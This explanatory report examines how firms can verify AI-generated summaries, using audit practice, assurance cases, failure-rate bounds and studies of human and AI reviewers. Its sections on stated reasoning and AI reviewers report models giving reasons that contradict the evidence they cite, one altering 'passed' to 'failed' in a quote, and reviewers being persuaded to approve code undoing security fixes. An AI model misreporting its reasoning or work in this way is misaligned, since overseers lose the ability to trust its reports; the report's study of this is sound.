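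| Outside confirmation | Ask the client's lawyers about claims and the bank about loans | A lawsuit the company didn't disclose | A threat that nobody passed on to the lawyers |

Outside confirmation is especially useful for finding omissions because the auditor can ask a third party to confirm that something does not exist. For example, IAASA says an auditor can ask a customer to confirm that there is no "side agreement" that would change how the company should record a sale.

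A check's independence depends on where the error could have entered. If the tool's search step missed the March passage, a second answer derived from the same search results will miss it too. Recalculating a total from the figures in the summary tests the addition, but if the tool copied a loan amount incorrectly, both totals will contain that mistake.

In the third step of their system, Guo and colleagues kept a generated test only if it failed on a program known to lack the required behaviour. A firm could also choose its checks this way, by deleting the sentence about a legal claim from a sound summary and seeing whether the check flags the omission. Asking the tool "Are you sure this is complete?" may well get the same answer with or without the sentence.

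For some conclusions, none of these checks is decisive. The auditor can confirm the cash balance and the terms of the bank's warning, but cannot establish by calculation or letter whether the company will survive the year. Checking also takes time. A person who makes a proper second derivation has to read all 240 pages, which removes most of the time saved by the summary. Firms therefore have a strong incentive to use evidence from the models themselves, which is quicker to get.

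### The model's stated reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will give reasons when asked. These explanations are testimony, but reviewers have a reasonable case for using them. Stated reasoning can reveal a wrong assumption and gives the reviewer specific steps to check. It can also contain an admission. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, agents' reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions the researchers had deliberately introduced.

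If that rate held for summaries, the absence of a reported omission would also be useful evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries leave out something serious, and the tool never reports an omission it didn't make. It would report about 8 of the 10, leaving about 2 deficient summaries among the other 92. The chance that a summary is deficient would therefore fall from 10% to about 2% when the tool reports no omission.

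The objection is that nobody knows whether the rate would hold. Guo and colleagues point out that self-reports depend on the agent being honest. An honest agent also can't report an omission it hasn't noticed, as with the number 1 in the Django patch. A firm would have to measure the rate on its own tool, with the kinds of omissions that tool makes.

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reviewer wants from the reasoning. An auditor checking a calculation can ignore it. If every step is correct and the figures match the minutes, the total is right, even if the model found it some other way and wrote the steps afterwards. But a statement such as "I examined all twelve meetings and found no legal disputes" contains no argument to check. It is useful only if it accurately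 describes what the model did and found, and the auditor can't establish that from the text alone.

The AI reviewers in the experiment sometimes gave misleading reasons for their votes. Guo and colleagues examined 198 votes in which Qwen 2.5 72B rejected an acceptable patch despite having the official test results. In 173 of them, the stated reason contradicted the evidence the model cited. Typically, the model gave failed tests as its reason and then quoted a line showing that they had passed. Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake in all five of its votes on the PHP patch, and in one vote it changed "passed" to "failed" inside the quotation.

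A developer who read only the reasons would have believed that the tests failed, but comparing them with the test results would have exposed the error in seconds. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models misread the evidence. The models may instead have voted for another reason and then produced a justification, and the text doesn't show which happened.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behaviour. Guo and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) on this risk. They also cite Melo and colleagues (2026), who showed that persuasive descriptions could lead AI reviewers to approve code changes that undid security fixes. However, Sreevatsa and colleagues (2026) found that simple rules for making an agent's work easier to read improved monitoring by a weaker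 model.

An auditor can most sensibly use the tool's stated reasoning as a list of leads. If a dispute appears in the reasoning but is dismissed as too minor to include, the auditor should open the passage. If no disputes appear, the auditor shouldn't conclude that there were none unless the firm has measured how often the tool fails to report them.

### A second AI model as the reviewer

A second model could read all 240 pages in minutes and compare them with the summary. There is good evidence that AI reviewers are already useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

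On a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in the human reviews. Newer models have since replaced the three that the study tested and may well do better.

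Requiring a second model to agree with the first can also reduce errors. In Demir's experiment on legal citations, this roughly halved the wrong citations but sent many more items to a person.

A model that writes good criticisms may still be poor at deciding whether work is acceptable. Guo and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that AI judges barely beat chance on difficult questions of correctness. Guo and colleagues also cite studies which found that judges favour longer answers and their own output, and can change their verdict on a program after edits that don't affect what it does. In Guo and colleagues' own results, reviewers without a decisive check could hardly separate good patches from bad ones. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose weaker models, so a current leading model would probably have done better.

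A deeper objection concerns shared errors. The chance that two models both miss a lawsuit is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two models each miss 10% of lawsuits. If their errors are independent, both models miss the same 1% of lawsuits. But an oddly worded threat to sue is likely to confuse both models, so the second might miss 60% of the lawsuits that the first missed. Both would then miss the same 6%. The second model's overall miss rate is 10% in either case, so a firm has to test it on the cases that the first model got wrong to tell the difference.

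Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that AI reviewers resemble each other. By their measure, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of the issues they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. This measures overlap in what reviewers noticed, not in what they missed, and some of the overlap may be correct criticism that any good reviewer should make. Still, it suggests that a panel of AI models adds less variety than a panel of people. The experts also identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in AI reviews but not in human ones. One was losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files, which would be a serious problem in a reviewer of 240 pages of minutes.

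Asking one model several times is no substitute for a second opinion. Guo and colleagues found that raising the number of votes from five to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three percentage points on average. Yorke's comparison of eight set-ups of one model, described earlier, found that all eight could give the same answer even when it differed from the human coders' label.

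A theoretical argument about what AI reviewers should produce comes from You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*. In their model, each paper has a true quality T. With probability q, reviewers check the work properly and the score reflects T. Otherwise, they rely on appearances, and the score contains an error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance of T, the correlation between scores and true quality is:

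ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

With r = 4, checking everything gives a correlation of 1, checking half gives 0.71, and checking nothing gives 0.45. The formula treats every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgement. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and the rest not at all, (1 − q)² becomes (1 − q), and the correlation at q = 0.5 falls to 0.58.

The value of q falls when claims arrive faster than reviewers can check them. AI makes claims easier to produce, so You and colleagues argue that AI reviewers should increase the amount of real checking. An AI reviewer that imitates human verdicts produces more scores without raising q, and authors can exploit it. You and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which authors could get past an AI checklist assistant by inventing justifications. Their argument relies on a simplified model and has not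 been tested experimentally, but it is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that better evidence helped more than additional votes.

For the minutes, the second model should therefore return something the auditor can check, such as "Passage Mar-14 records a threat to sue, and the summary doesn't mention it." The auditor can confirm this in a minute by opening the passage, and the evidence is then grounded. "The summary is incomplete" is only more testimony because it doesn't point to anything the auditor can check. Each false alarm also takes a minute to check, which is tolerable for ten but perhaps not for three hundred.

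When a second model reports that the first model left nothing out, the auditor has no passage to check. The report's value depends entirely on how often the second model finds the first model's omissions, and the auditor has little reason to rely on it unless someone has measured that rate.

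## From evidence to an assurance claim

After a firm measures how often its checks miss errors, someone still has to state what the measurement supports. Firms often just say that "outputs are reviewed by a human", which is true whether a trainee glances at each summary for ten seconds or a partner spends a day on it. A client who reads this will probably conclude that serious errors don't get through, which is a different claim and may be false.

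### Making the claim testable

To test a claim about reviewed outputs, the tester has to know six things. Here they are for the board-minutes tool, with invented details:

| Detail | What the vague claim leaves open | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which model and prompts produced the outputs | Version 3.2 of the tool, with the model and prompts installed on 1 June |
| Task | What the outputs are for, and what the review involves | Summarising a year's minutes to help plan an audit, with a one-hour review by an audit senior |
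| Population of cases | Whose minutes | Typed English minutes of UK private companies |
| Error definition | What the reviewer should catch | A missing or misstated matter that two specialists agree should change the audit plan |
| Threshold | How many errors are tolerable | At most 1% of the summaries that seniors accept |
| Confidence | How sure the firm is | 95% |

The firm can test this by collecting summaries that seniors accepted under these conditions and having specialists compare each one with the full minutes. It has to calculate the error rate from accepted summaries only, because a rate for all summaries would measure the tool's performance without the reviewer's checks.

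The error definition is easy to get wrong, even with a standard measure. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points out that "faithfulness" scores can measure either whether the source supports a statement or only whether the source doesn't contradict it. If the minutes never mention staff numbers, "the company employs 400 people" fails the first test and passes the second. The foundation also describes a score that weights every fact in a medical summary equally. A summary of a colonoscopy report could get 19 out of 20 facts right and score 95%, even though the wrong one was the number of polyps.

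### Does the test match the claim?

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they actually test, and do the two match? It deals mainly with developers who test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim that it can reason. The same questions work for an audit firm:

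| What the firm claims | What it tested | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviews every summary. | The log contains a named auditor's acceptance for each one. | Only if "reviews" means "accepts" |
| Human review catches serious errors. | The same log | No, because nobody compared the summaries with the minutes |
| The tool summarises private companies' minutes accurately. | 100 sets of minutes from listed companies | Only if the two kinds of minutes are similar |
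| The tool understands audit risk. | An accountancy exam | No, because the exam tests much less than the claim covers |

The last claim differs from the others because it is about a construct. Stanford HAI uses that term for something people can't measure directly, such as intelligence, and calls something they can measure directly a criterion. "Understands audit risk" is a construct, while whether a summary mentions a £4 million loan is a criterion. A firm that makes a claim about a construct needs a further argument that its test results reflect that construct. Usually the firm would do better to make a claim about the criterion, which is what the auditor needs to know about.

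### An assurance case for the minutes tool

Even a well-specified claim depends on several things being true at once, and an assurance case sets them out. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers in safety-critical industries have used such cases for over fifty years. Engineers often draw the cases as tree diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms and evidence in circles, but a table is enough for a small case.

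The top claim is that, for the version, task and population given above, at most 1% of the summaries auditors accept this season have a serious deficiency.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specialists found no serious deficiency in 300 accepted summaries. | Their comparison of each summary with the minutes | The test team dropped ten awkward cases before counting. |
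| 2. The specialists would have noticed one. | Two of them listed the important matters separately, and their lists agree. | A lawsuit later reveals a threat that both overlooked. |
| 3. The test cases resemble this season's minutes. | The firm drew them at random from last year's clients. | Many new clients send scanned, handwritten minutes. |
| 4. The tool is the one the firm tested. | Version identifiers in the audit trail | The supplier replaced the model in August. |
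| 5. Auditors review summaries as the seniors did in the test. | Logs and a sample of review files | Most auditors accept a summary within a minute. |

The reasoning step is that the test result applies to this season's work if all five sub-claims hold. If any of them fails, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the evidence for the others is strong.

Facts can defeat a case in two ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. If specialists check another 100 accepted summaries in October and find six with serious deficiencies, they have rebutted the top claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the specialists had the tool's summary open while they listed the important matters. The summaries might still be fine, but the specialists may have overlooked whatever the tool overlooked, so the test no longer shows much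 about omissions.

The case still needs a separate argument for why 1% is tolerable, for example that the team would probably hear about most legal claims from the client's lawyers.

### Can AI review an assurance case?

Yu and colleagues mention that the assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a case this large first have to extract the argument, a task people in the field call "industrial archaeology", and they may end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

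Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They used four published cases, for a lane-keeping system, a self-driving car component, a painkiller pump and a messaging server. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 reviewed each case against each of four criteria, such as whether every claim has support and what might defeat the argument. Five runs with each of three prompt styles produced 960 reviews. One co-author scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

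Detailed prompts helped a lot. With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, each model's average score was between 1.95 and 2.53, compared with 2.92 to 3.59 for a plain prompt. But the models' own ratings of the cases agreed about as often as expected by chance. The agreement statistic ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

In the pump's assurance case, the claim that the design prevents overdoses had no supporting argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested test results that could fill it. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reported a gap under the claim about doses that are too small, although that claim had support. The published diagram gives both claims the same label, which apparently confused the model. All four models sometimes missed claims with no support, the fault a reviewer most needs to find.

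The scores measure how good the reviews seemed to one reader. Yu and colleagues had no reference list of faults, so they could not calculate what share of them the reviews caught. Newer models would probably do better. For now, the evidence supports using a model to suggest weaknesses in an assurance case, but it gives firms no basis for treating a favourable AI review as approval.

### What 300 clean tests show

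Sub-claim 1 reports no failures in 300 tests, yet the top claim allows a failure rate of up to 1%, because a tool that sometimes fails can still pass every test. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A clean result is therefore quite compatible with a rate of 0.5% but would be surprising at 1% or more. Statisticians make this exact by finding the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

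(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound on the tool's failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were above that bound, a test of this size would show at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the tool's rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test.

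When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the bound. A hundred clean tests give a bound of about 3%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. Failures raise the bound. One failure in 300 tests gives about 1.6%, and the firm would need 473 tests with only one failure to get back to 1%. The firm has to choose the number of tests in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

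In the earlier example, specialists found three deficient summaries in 100. The same method gives an upper bound of 7.6% on the rate of deficient summaries, so that test doesn't support the claim that the tool succeeds at least 95% of the time. Finding three deficient summaries in 153 would support it.

Detecting rare failures takes much larger tests than people expect. A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure.

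The bound also depends on the other sub-claims, and small breaches can change it a lot:

- **Cases that come in groups.** Suppose the 300 sets of minutes come from 30 clients, with ten years from each. If the tool's errors depend on how a client's secretary writes, the ten years may all pass or fail together. In the worst case, the firm has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 9.5%.
- **Cases outside the test.** If 10% of this season's minutes are handwritten and the test had none, the 1% bound covers only the other 90%. The tool could fail on every handwritten set, which would make the overall rate as high as 10.9%.
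- **Imperfect specialists.** If specialists notice only half of the serious deficiencies, a clean result gives a bound of about 2%.

An update to the model removes the bound on the failure rate. If the supplier replaces the model in August, the firm has 300 tests of the old version and none of the new one, whose failure rate could be anything. The firm may reasonably expect the new model to be at least as good, but that is a judgement about the supplier and the change, and the 300 tests measured neither. Forty clean tests of the new version would give a bound of 7.2%, and 300 would bring it back to 1%. The firm can reuse the old minutes for these tests, provided nobody has adjusted the prompts to do well on them. A new prompt template also removes the bound, so someone has to check the version identifiers throughout the season.

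### Design, implementation and operation

The fifth sub-claim, that auditors review summaries the way the seniors did in the test, concerns a control. Auditors ask three questions about any control. The firm's method might, for instance, require a senior to open every cited passage and search the uncited ones for signs of legal claims.

| | Question | Evidence | How the review might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
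| Design | Would the review catch serious errors if people did it as written? | The written method, and trials with errors that the firm has planted | The search terms miss "reserved its rights". |
| Implementation | Has the firm put the review in place? | One summary followed through the software from draft to acceptance | The "accept" button works before the senior has opened anything. |
| Operation | Did people carry it out all year? | A sample of reviews from the whole year, with logs and notes | In the busy season, seniors skip the search. |

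A policy document is evidence of design only. A demonstration of the software adds evidence of implementation on one day. Evidence of operation takes the most work to collect, and the period the reviews cover matters as much as the number of reviews. Sixty reviews from June provide little evidence of what happened in January, when most of the work might take place.

If the firm samples 60 of the year's 2,000 reviews at random and all of them followed the method, the upper bound on the share of reviews that didn't follow it is about 5%. This bound doesn't cover errors that the method itself misses.

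The number of rejections is a useful check on all three. Suppose tests show that 3% of the tool's drafts have a serious deficiency. About 60 of 2,000 drafts should then have one, and seniors who catch half of them would reject about 30. If the log shows no rejections all year, either the tool has become much better than it was in the tests or the review isn't working.

Some formal standards check only whether an organisation has a process. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 assurance professionals and other experts, several of whom criticised such standards. One complained that a company could comply with parts of ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount, and that "I could build a Walmart between the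 two". The claim "outputs are reviewed by a human" has the same weakness, because either a cursory or a thorough review would satisfy it.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, intended to make assessors grade quality as well as existence. It has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each role, a grading table called a maturity matrix, and a template for the final report.

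The assessor interviews everyone from senior leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses the maturity matrix to give each topic two grades, one for the process and one for the outcome, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that has never considered how people do the task today gets the lowest grade for process. If the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect, the outcome gets the lowest grade. The whole system then receives one of four ratings. The first, "inadequate access", is for systems the assessor couldn't examine, so that they aren't confused with systems the assessor examined and found poor.

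Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already decommissioned it. They interviewed four people there. The other tool, still in testing, was designed to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people for that case.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model alone would have missed. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the people meant to use it, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it,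 so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost. For this reason, and because problems cost less to fix early, Kim and colleagues think assurance may be most valuable before anyone builds the system.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most found it sound and easy to learn, but one found it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

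This is weak evidence that the framework works, as Kim and colleagues largely acknowledge. Its designers ran both pilots and used the first to help write the maturity matrix. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so the outcome half of the framework remains almost untested. An outside assessor with so little material might have to give the first rating, "inadequate access". A centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI testing, provided part of the funding. Kim and colleagues propose that future studies follow organisations over time and compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't.

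### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore, by contrast, used technical tests and did not examine process. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be in use or intended for use, and someone other than the builder or user had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The applications included an airport chatbot, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a tool that summarises medical reports. Twelve of the 17 had a person checking or approving the work.

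Each pair chose the risks, the measures, the test cases and the method of scoring. Inaccuracy was the most common risk they tested. Standard benchmarks were of little use except for general risks such as toxic content, because no public test covers a company's own documents. Finding or generating suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the applications. Most of the testing firms used language models to score at least some outputs and people to check those scores.

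Testing the steps inside an application can help locate errors, as the medical tool at Changi General Hospital shows. The tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends a schedule of check-ups based on clinical guidelines. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then added two checks. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and the other ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see whether the recommendation followed. If a recommendation is wrong, these checks help show whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Both checks used ordinary programs, so they didn't depend on another model's judgement.

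Most testers used a few hundred cases and often spent 50 to 100 hours in total. With that few cases, even a test with no failures can't support a claim that the failure rate is much below 1%. The organisers deliberately didn't ask for the results, so the applications' performance is not public. The pilot is therefore evidence about how people test and what gets in their way, but it can't show whether outside testing made any application more reliable.

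The foundation's parent body opened a consultation on a "starter kit" of voluntary testing guidelines for four risks, including hallucination and data disclosure. By the time the foundation published its findings, the first members of a second group of participants had joined. Participants asked for accreditation of testing firms and for common standards, so that two testers of the same system would reach the same result.

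### Insiders and outsiders

Both projects relied on outsiders, but people disagree about who counts as one. Groves and colleagues call an assessment first-party if a company assesses itself, second-party if the assessor has a contract with the company, and third-party only if there is no such contract. For Kim and colleagues, a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. If the audit firm asks another department to test the minutes tool, that department is a third party for Kim and colleagues but a first party for Groves and colleagues. A consultancy paid by the firm would be a third party in everyday speech, but Groves and colleagues would call it a second party. A reader who sees "independently assured" should therefore ask who chose the assessor and who paid.

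Independence matters because testing involves many small judgements, and people who want a tool to pass may make them leniently. Suppose specialists find one omission in 300 summaries, and the team that built the tool decides it was minor. That decision lowers the upper bound from 1.6% to 1%. An outsider has less reason to be lenient, but still has some if they hope for repeat business.

Helping the client can also weaken independence. Two of the experts who spoke to Kim and colleagues wanted assessors to partner with organisations and help them improve. But an assessor who recommends a review method and later grades it is partly grading their own advice. For the same reason, one of Groves and colleagues' interviewees stressed the difference between auditing and providing services before an audit.

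Insiders have better access than outsiders because they know which design choices were doubtful and can see the prompts and logs. In Singapore, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing of five of the 17 applications, and testers couldn't see enough of the internal steps in four. An outsider who can examine only the final summaries would struggle to check the fourth and fifth sub-claims in the assurance case, because both depend on the firm's records.

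Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted assessors to have technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They doubted that one person could have all three in depth, so they favoured teams. An internal team may know the tool well but have no experience of auditing, while a client choosing an outside firm has little information for judging its competence. Almost all the interviewees saw some benefit in certifying assessors, but they disagreed about who should do it.

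The UK government wants a larger market for outside assessors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, notes that the UK's national accreditation body had not accredited any existing AI assurance certifications.

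The roadmap appeared two months after Groves and colleagues' study and addresses some of the same gaps. The UK government promised a skills framework, an innovation fund and a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the consortium would produce a code of ethics and the skills framework in its first year. The law firm Wiggin (2025) adds that the consortium would work out what information assessors need and consider technical ways to give them access to it. The government that made these plans ended in 2026.

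Companies also need a reason to accept third-party assurance. One expert told Kim and colleagues that the expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, because internal teams know the business better. Regulation or customer demands could provide that reason.

For the minutes tool, the firm's staff could sensibly run the large test, because they have the minutes and the logs. An outsider could check how they chose the cases, then draw 59 new ones and have different specialists judge the accepted summaries. If none is deficient, the upper bound on the deficiency rate is 5%. This is weaker than the firm's 1%, but it doesn't depend on the firm's choice of cases or its view of what is serious. If three of the 59 are deficient, the firm's 1% figure is doubtful, because a true rate of 1% would produce three or more only about 2% of the time.

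## How well people catch errors in AI output

The assurance case for the minutes tool depends on audit seniors noticing when a summary is wrong. A qualified person who reviews AI output can stop an error only if three things happen in turn. They have to look at the material that would reveal the error, recognise it, and then reject or correct the output:

P(stops the error) = P(looks) × P(recognises it, if they look) × P(acts, if they recognise it)

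A reviewer who manages each step 80% of the time stops only about half of the errors (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from a chatbot (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

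Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. For 22 physicians, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

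| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures, from the preprint, average over all six vignettes, including three on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in reasoning scores on the others was about 28 points. Physicians would then have put the right diagnosis first in roughly 54% to 62% of the vignettes with wrong advice. This only approximates how often they caught the errors, because some physicians may never have read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

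The model is old, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors. The trial is small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, while the results cover 44. There was no untrained group, so the trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. The physicians were diagnosing a patient, and people whose only task is to find mistakes in a document might do better.

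### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations caused harm by inducing automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect resembles the known harm of wrong information from any source. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a physician, and that error would not be automation bias.

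The trial can't settle this, because all the planted errors came from ChatGPT. It also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A better design would randomly assign physicians to three groups and give them the same cases. The two right-hand columns show invented scores that would favour each explanation:

| Advice | Any wrong information misleads | Wrong AI advice is especially misleading |
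|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong, with a colleague's name on it | 60% | 73% |
| The same text, with ChatGPT's name on it | 59% | 60% |

The drop from the first row to the second measures the harm of wrong information from a person. Any further drop in the third row measures the extra harm of attributing that information to a machine. Because automation bias involves too little scrutiny, the researchers should also log what physicians look up before answering. They could test whether an AI's fluent style matters by adding two groups that see the same label but different writing styles.

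Singh and colleagues' experiment varied the label in this way for code and found no statistically supported effect. That slightly favours Zwaan and colleagues' reading, though diagnosis may be different. People deferred to machines before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted an incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. As described, this study doesn't compare deference to the computer with deference to a mistaken colleague either.

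Whichever explanation is right, trained professionals failed to neutralise the errors. For a firm that relies on human review, the dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI might reduce the harm if the AI label causes it. But if any wrong answer misleads the person who reads it, reviewers need to form their own view before they see the AI's answer.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

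Xu and colleagues studied nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong answers more than experienced doctors did.

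However, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, and this included the physicians, despite their resistance. Seeing an explanation first produced particularly strong deference.

Radiologists in another experiment did much worse than Xu's physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped in both studies, but by such different amounts that a firm can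 infer little about a reviewer's likely catch rate from their job title.

The order effect supports the protocol from Huang and colleagues in which an accountant records an estimate before seeing the model's. This takes a few minutes for a number, but for the board minutes it would mean reading all 240 pages before opening the summary. As a compromise, the senior could first read the minutes of two meetings, about 40 pages, list what matters in them, and then compare the list with the summary. The senior would then have an independent view of those two meetings but not of the other ten.

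### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Another option is to tell reviewers where to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. Both groups received six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

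One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues therefore helped, though the interval is wide enough that the effect could be very small or large. Because the first trial used different physicians and a different model, we can't conclude that the cues removed about half of the 14-point harm it found. The cue trial also tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The light is probably more useful than the benchmark score if its rating is accurate, because it gives evidence about a specific case rather than encouraging general caution.

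That condition could fail in practice. Other models may easily recognise an error that a researcher inserted, but they might share an error that ChatGPT made itself, and the light would then be green. A physician who has learned to trust the light could do worse on those cases than one who never had it.

General distrust also has drawbacks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access apparently left much of its good advice unused. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that whether people should defer to a recommendation depends on its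 quality and the grounds for accepting it.

### Drafts that doctors edit

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task much closer to reviewing a summary. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit each draft before sending it. Four drafts contained a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

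*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to adequately fix each error in the drafts, a catch rate of only 25% to 35%. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. That is at most nine people per draft, so at least four others edited it without adequately fixing the error. An edit in an audit trail is therefore poor evidence that the editor found the error. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

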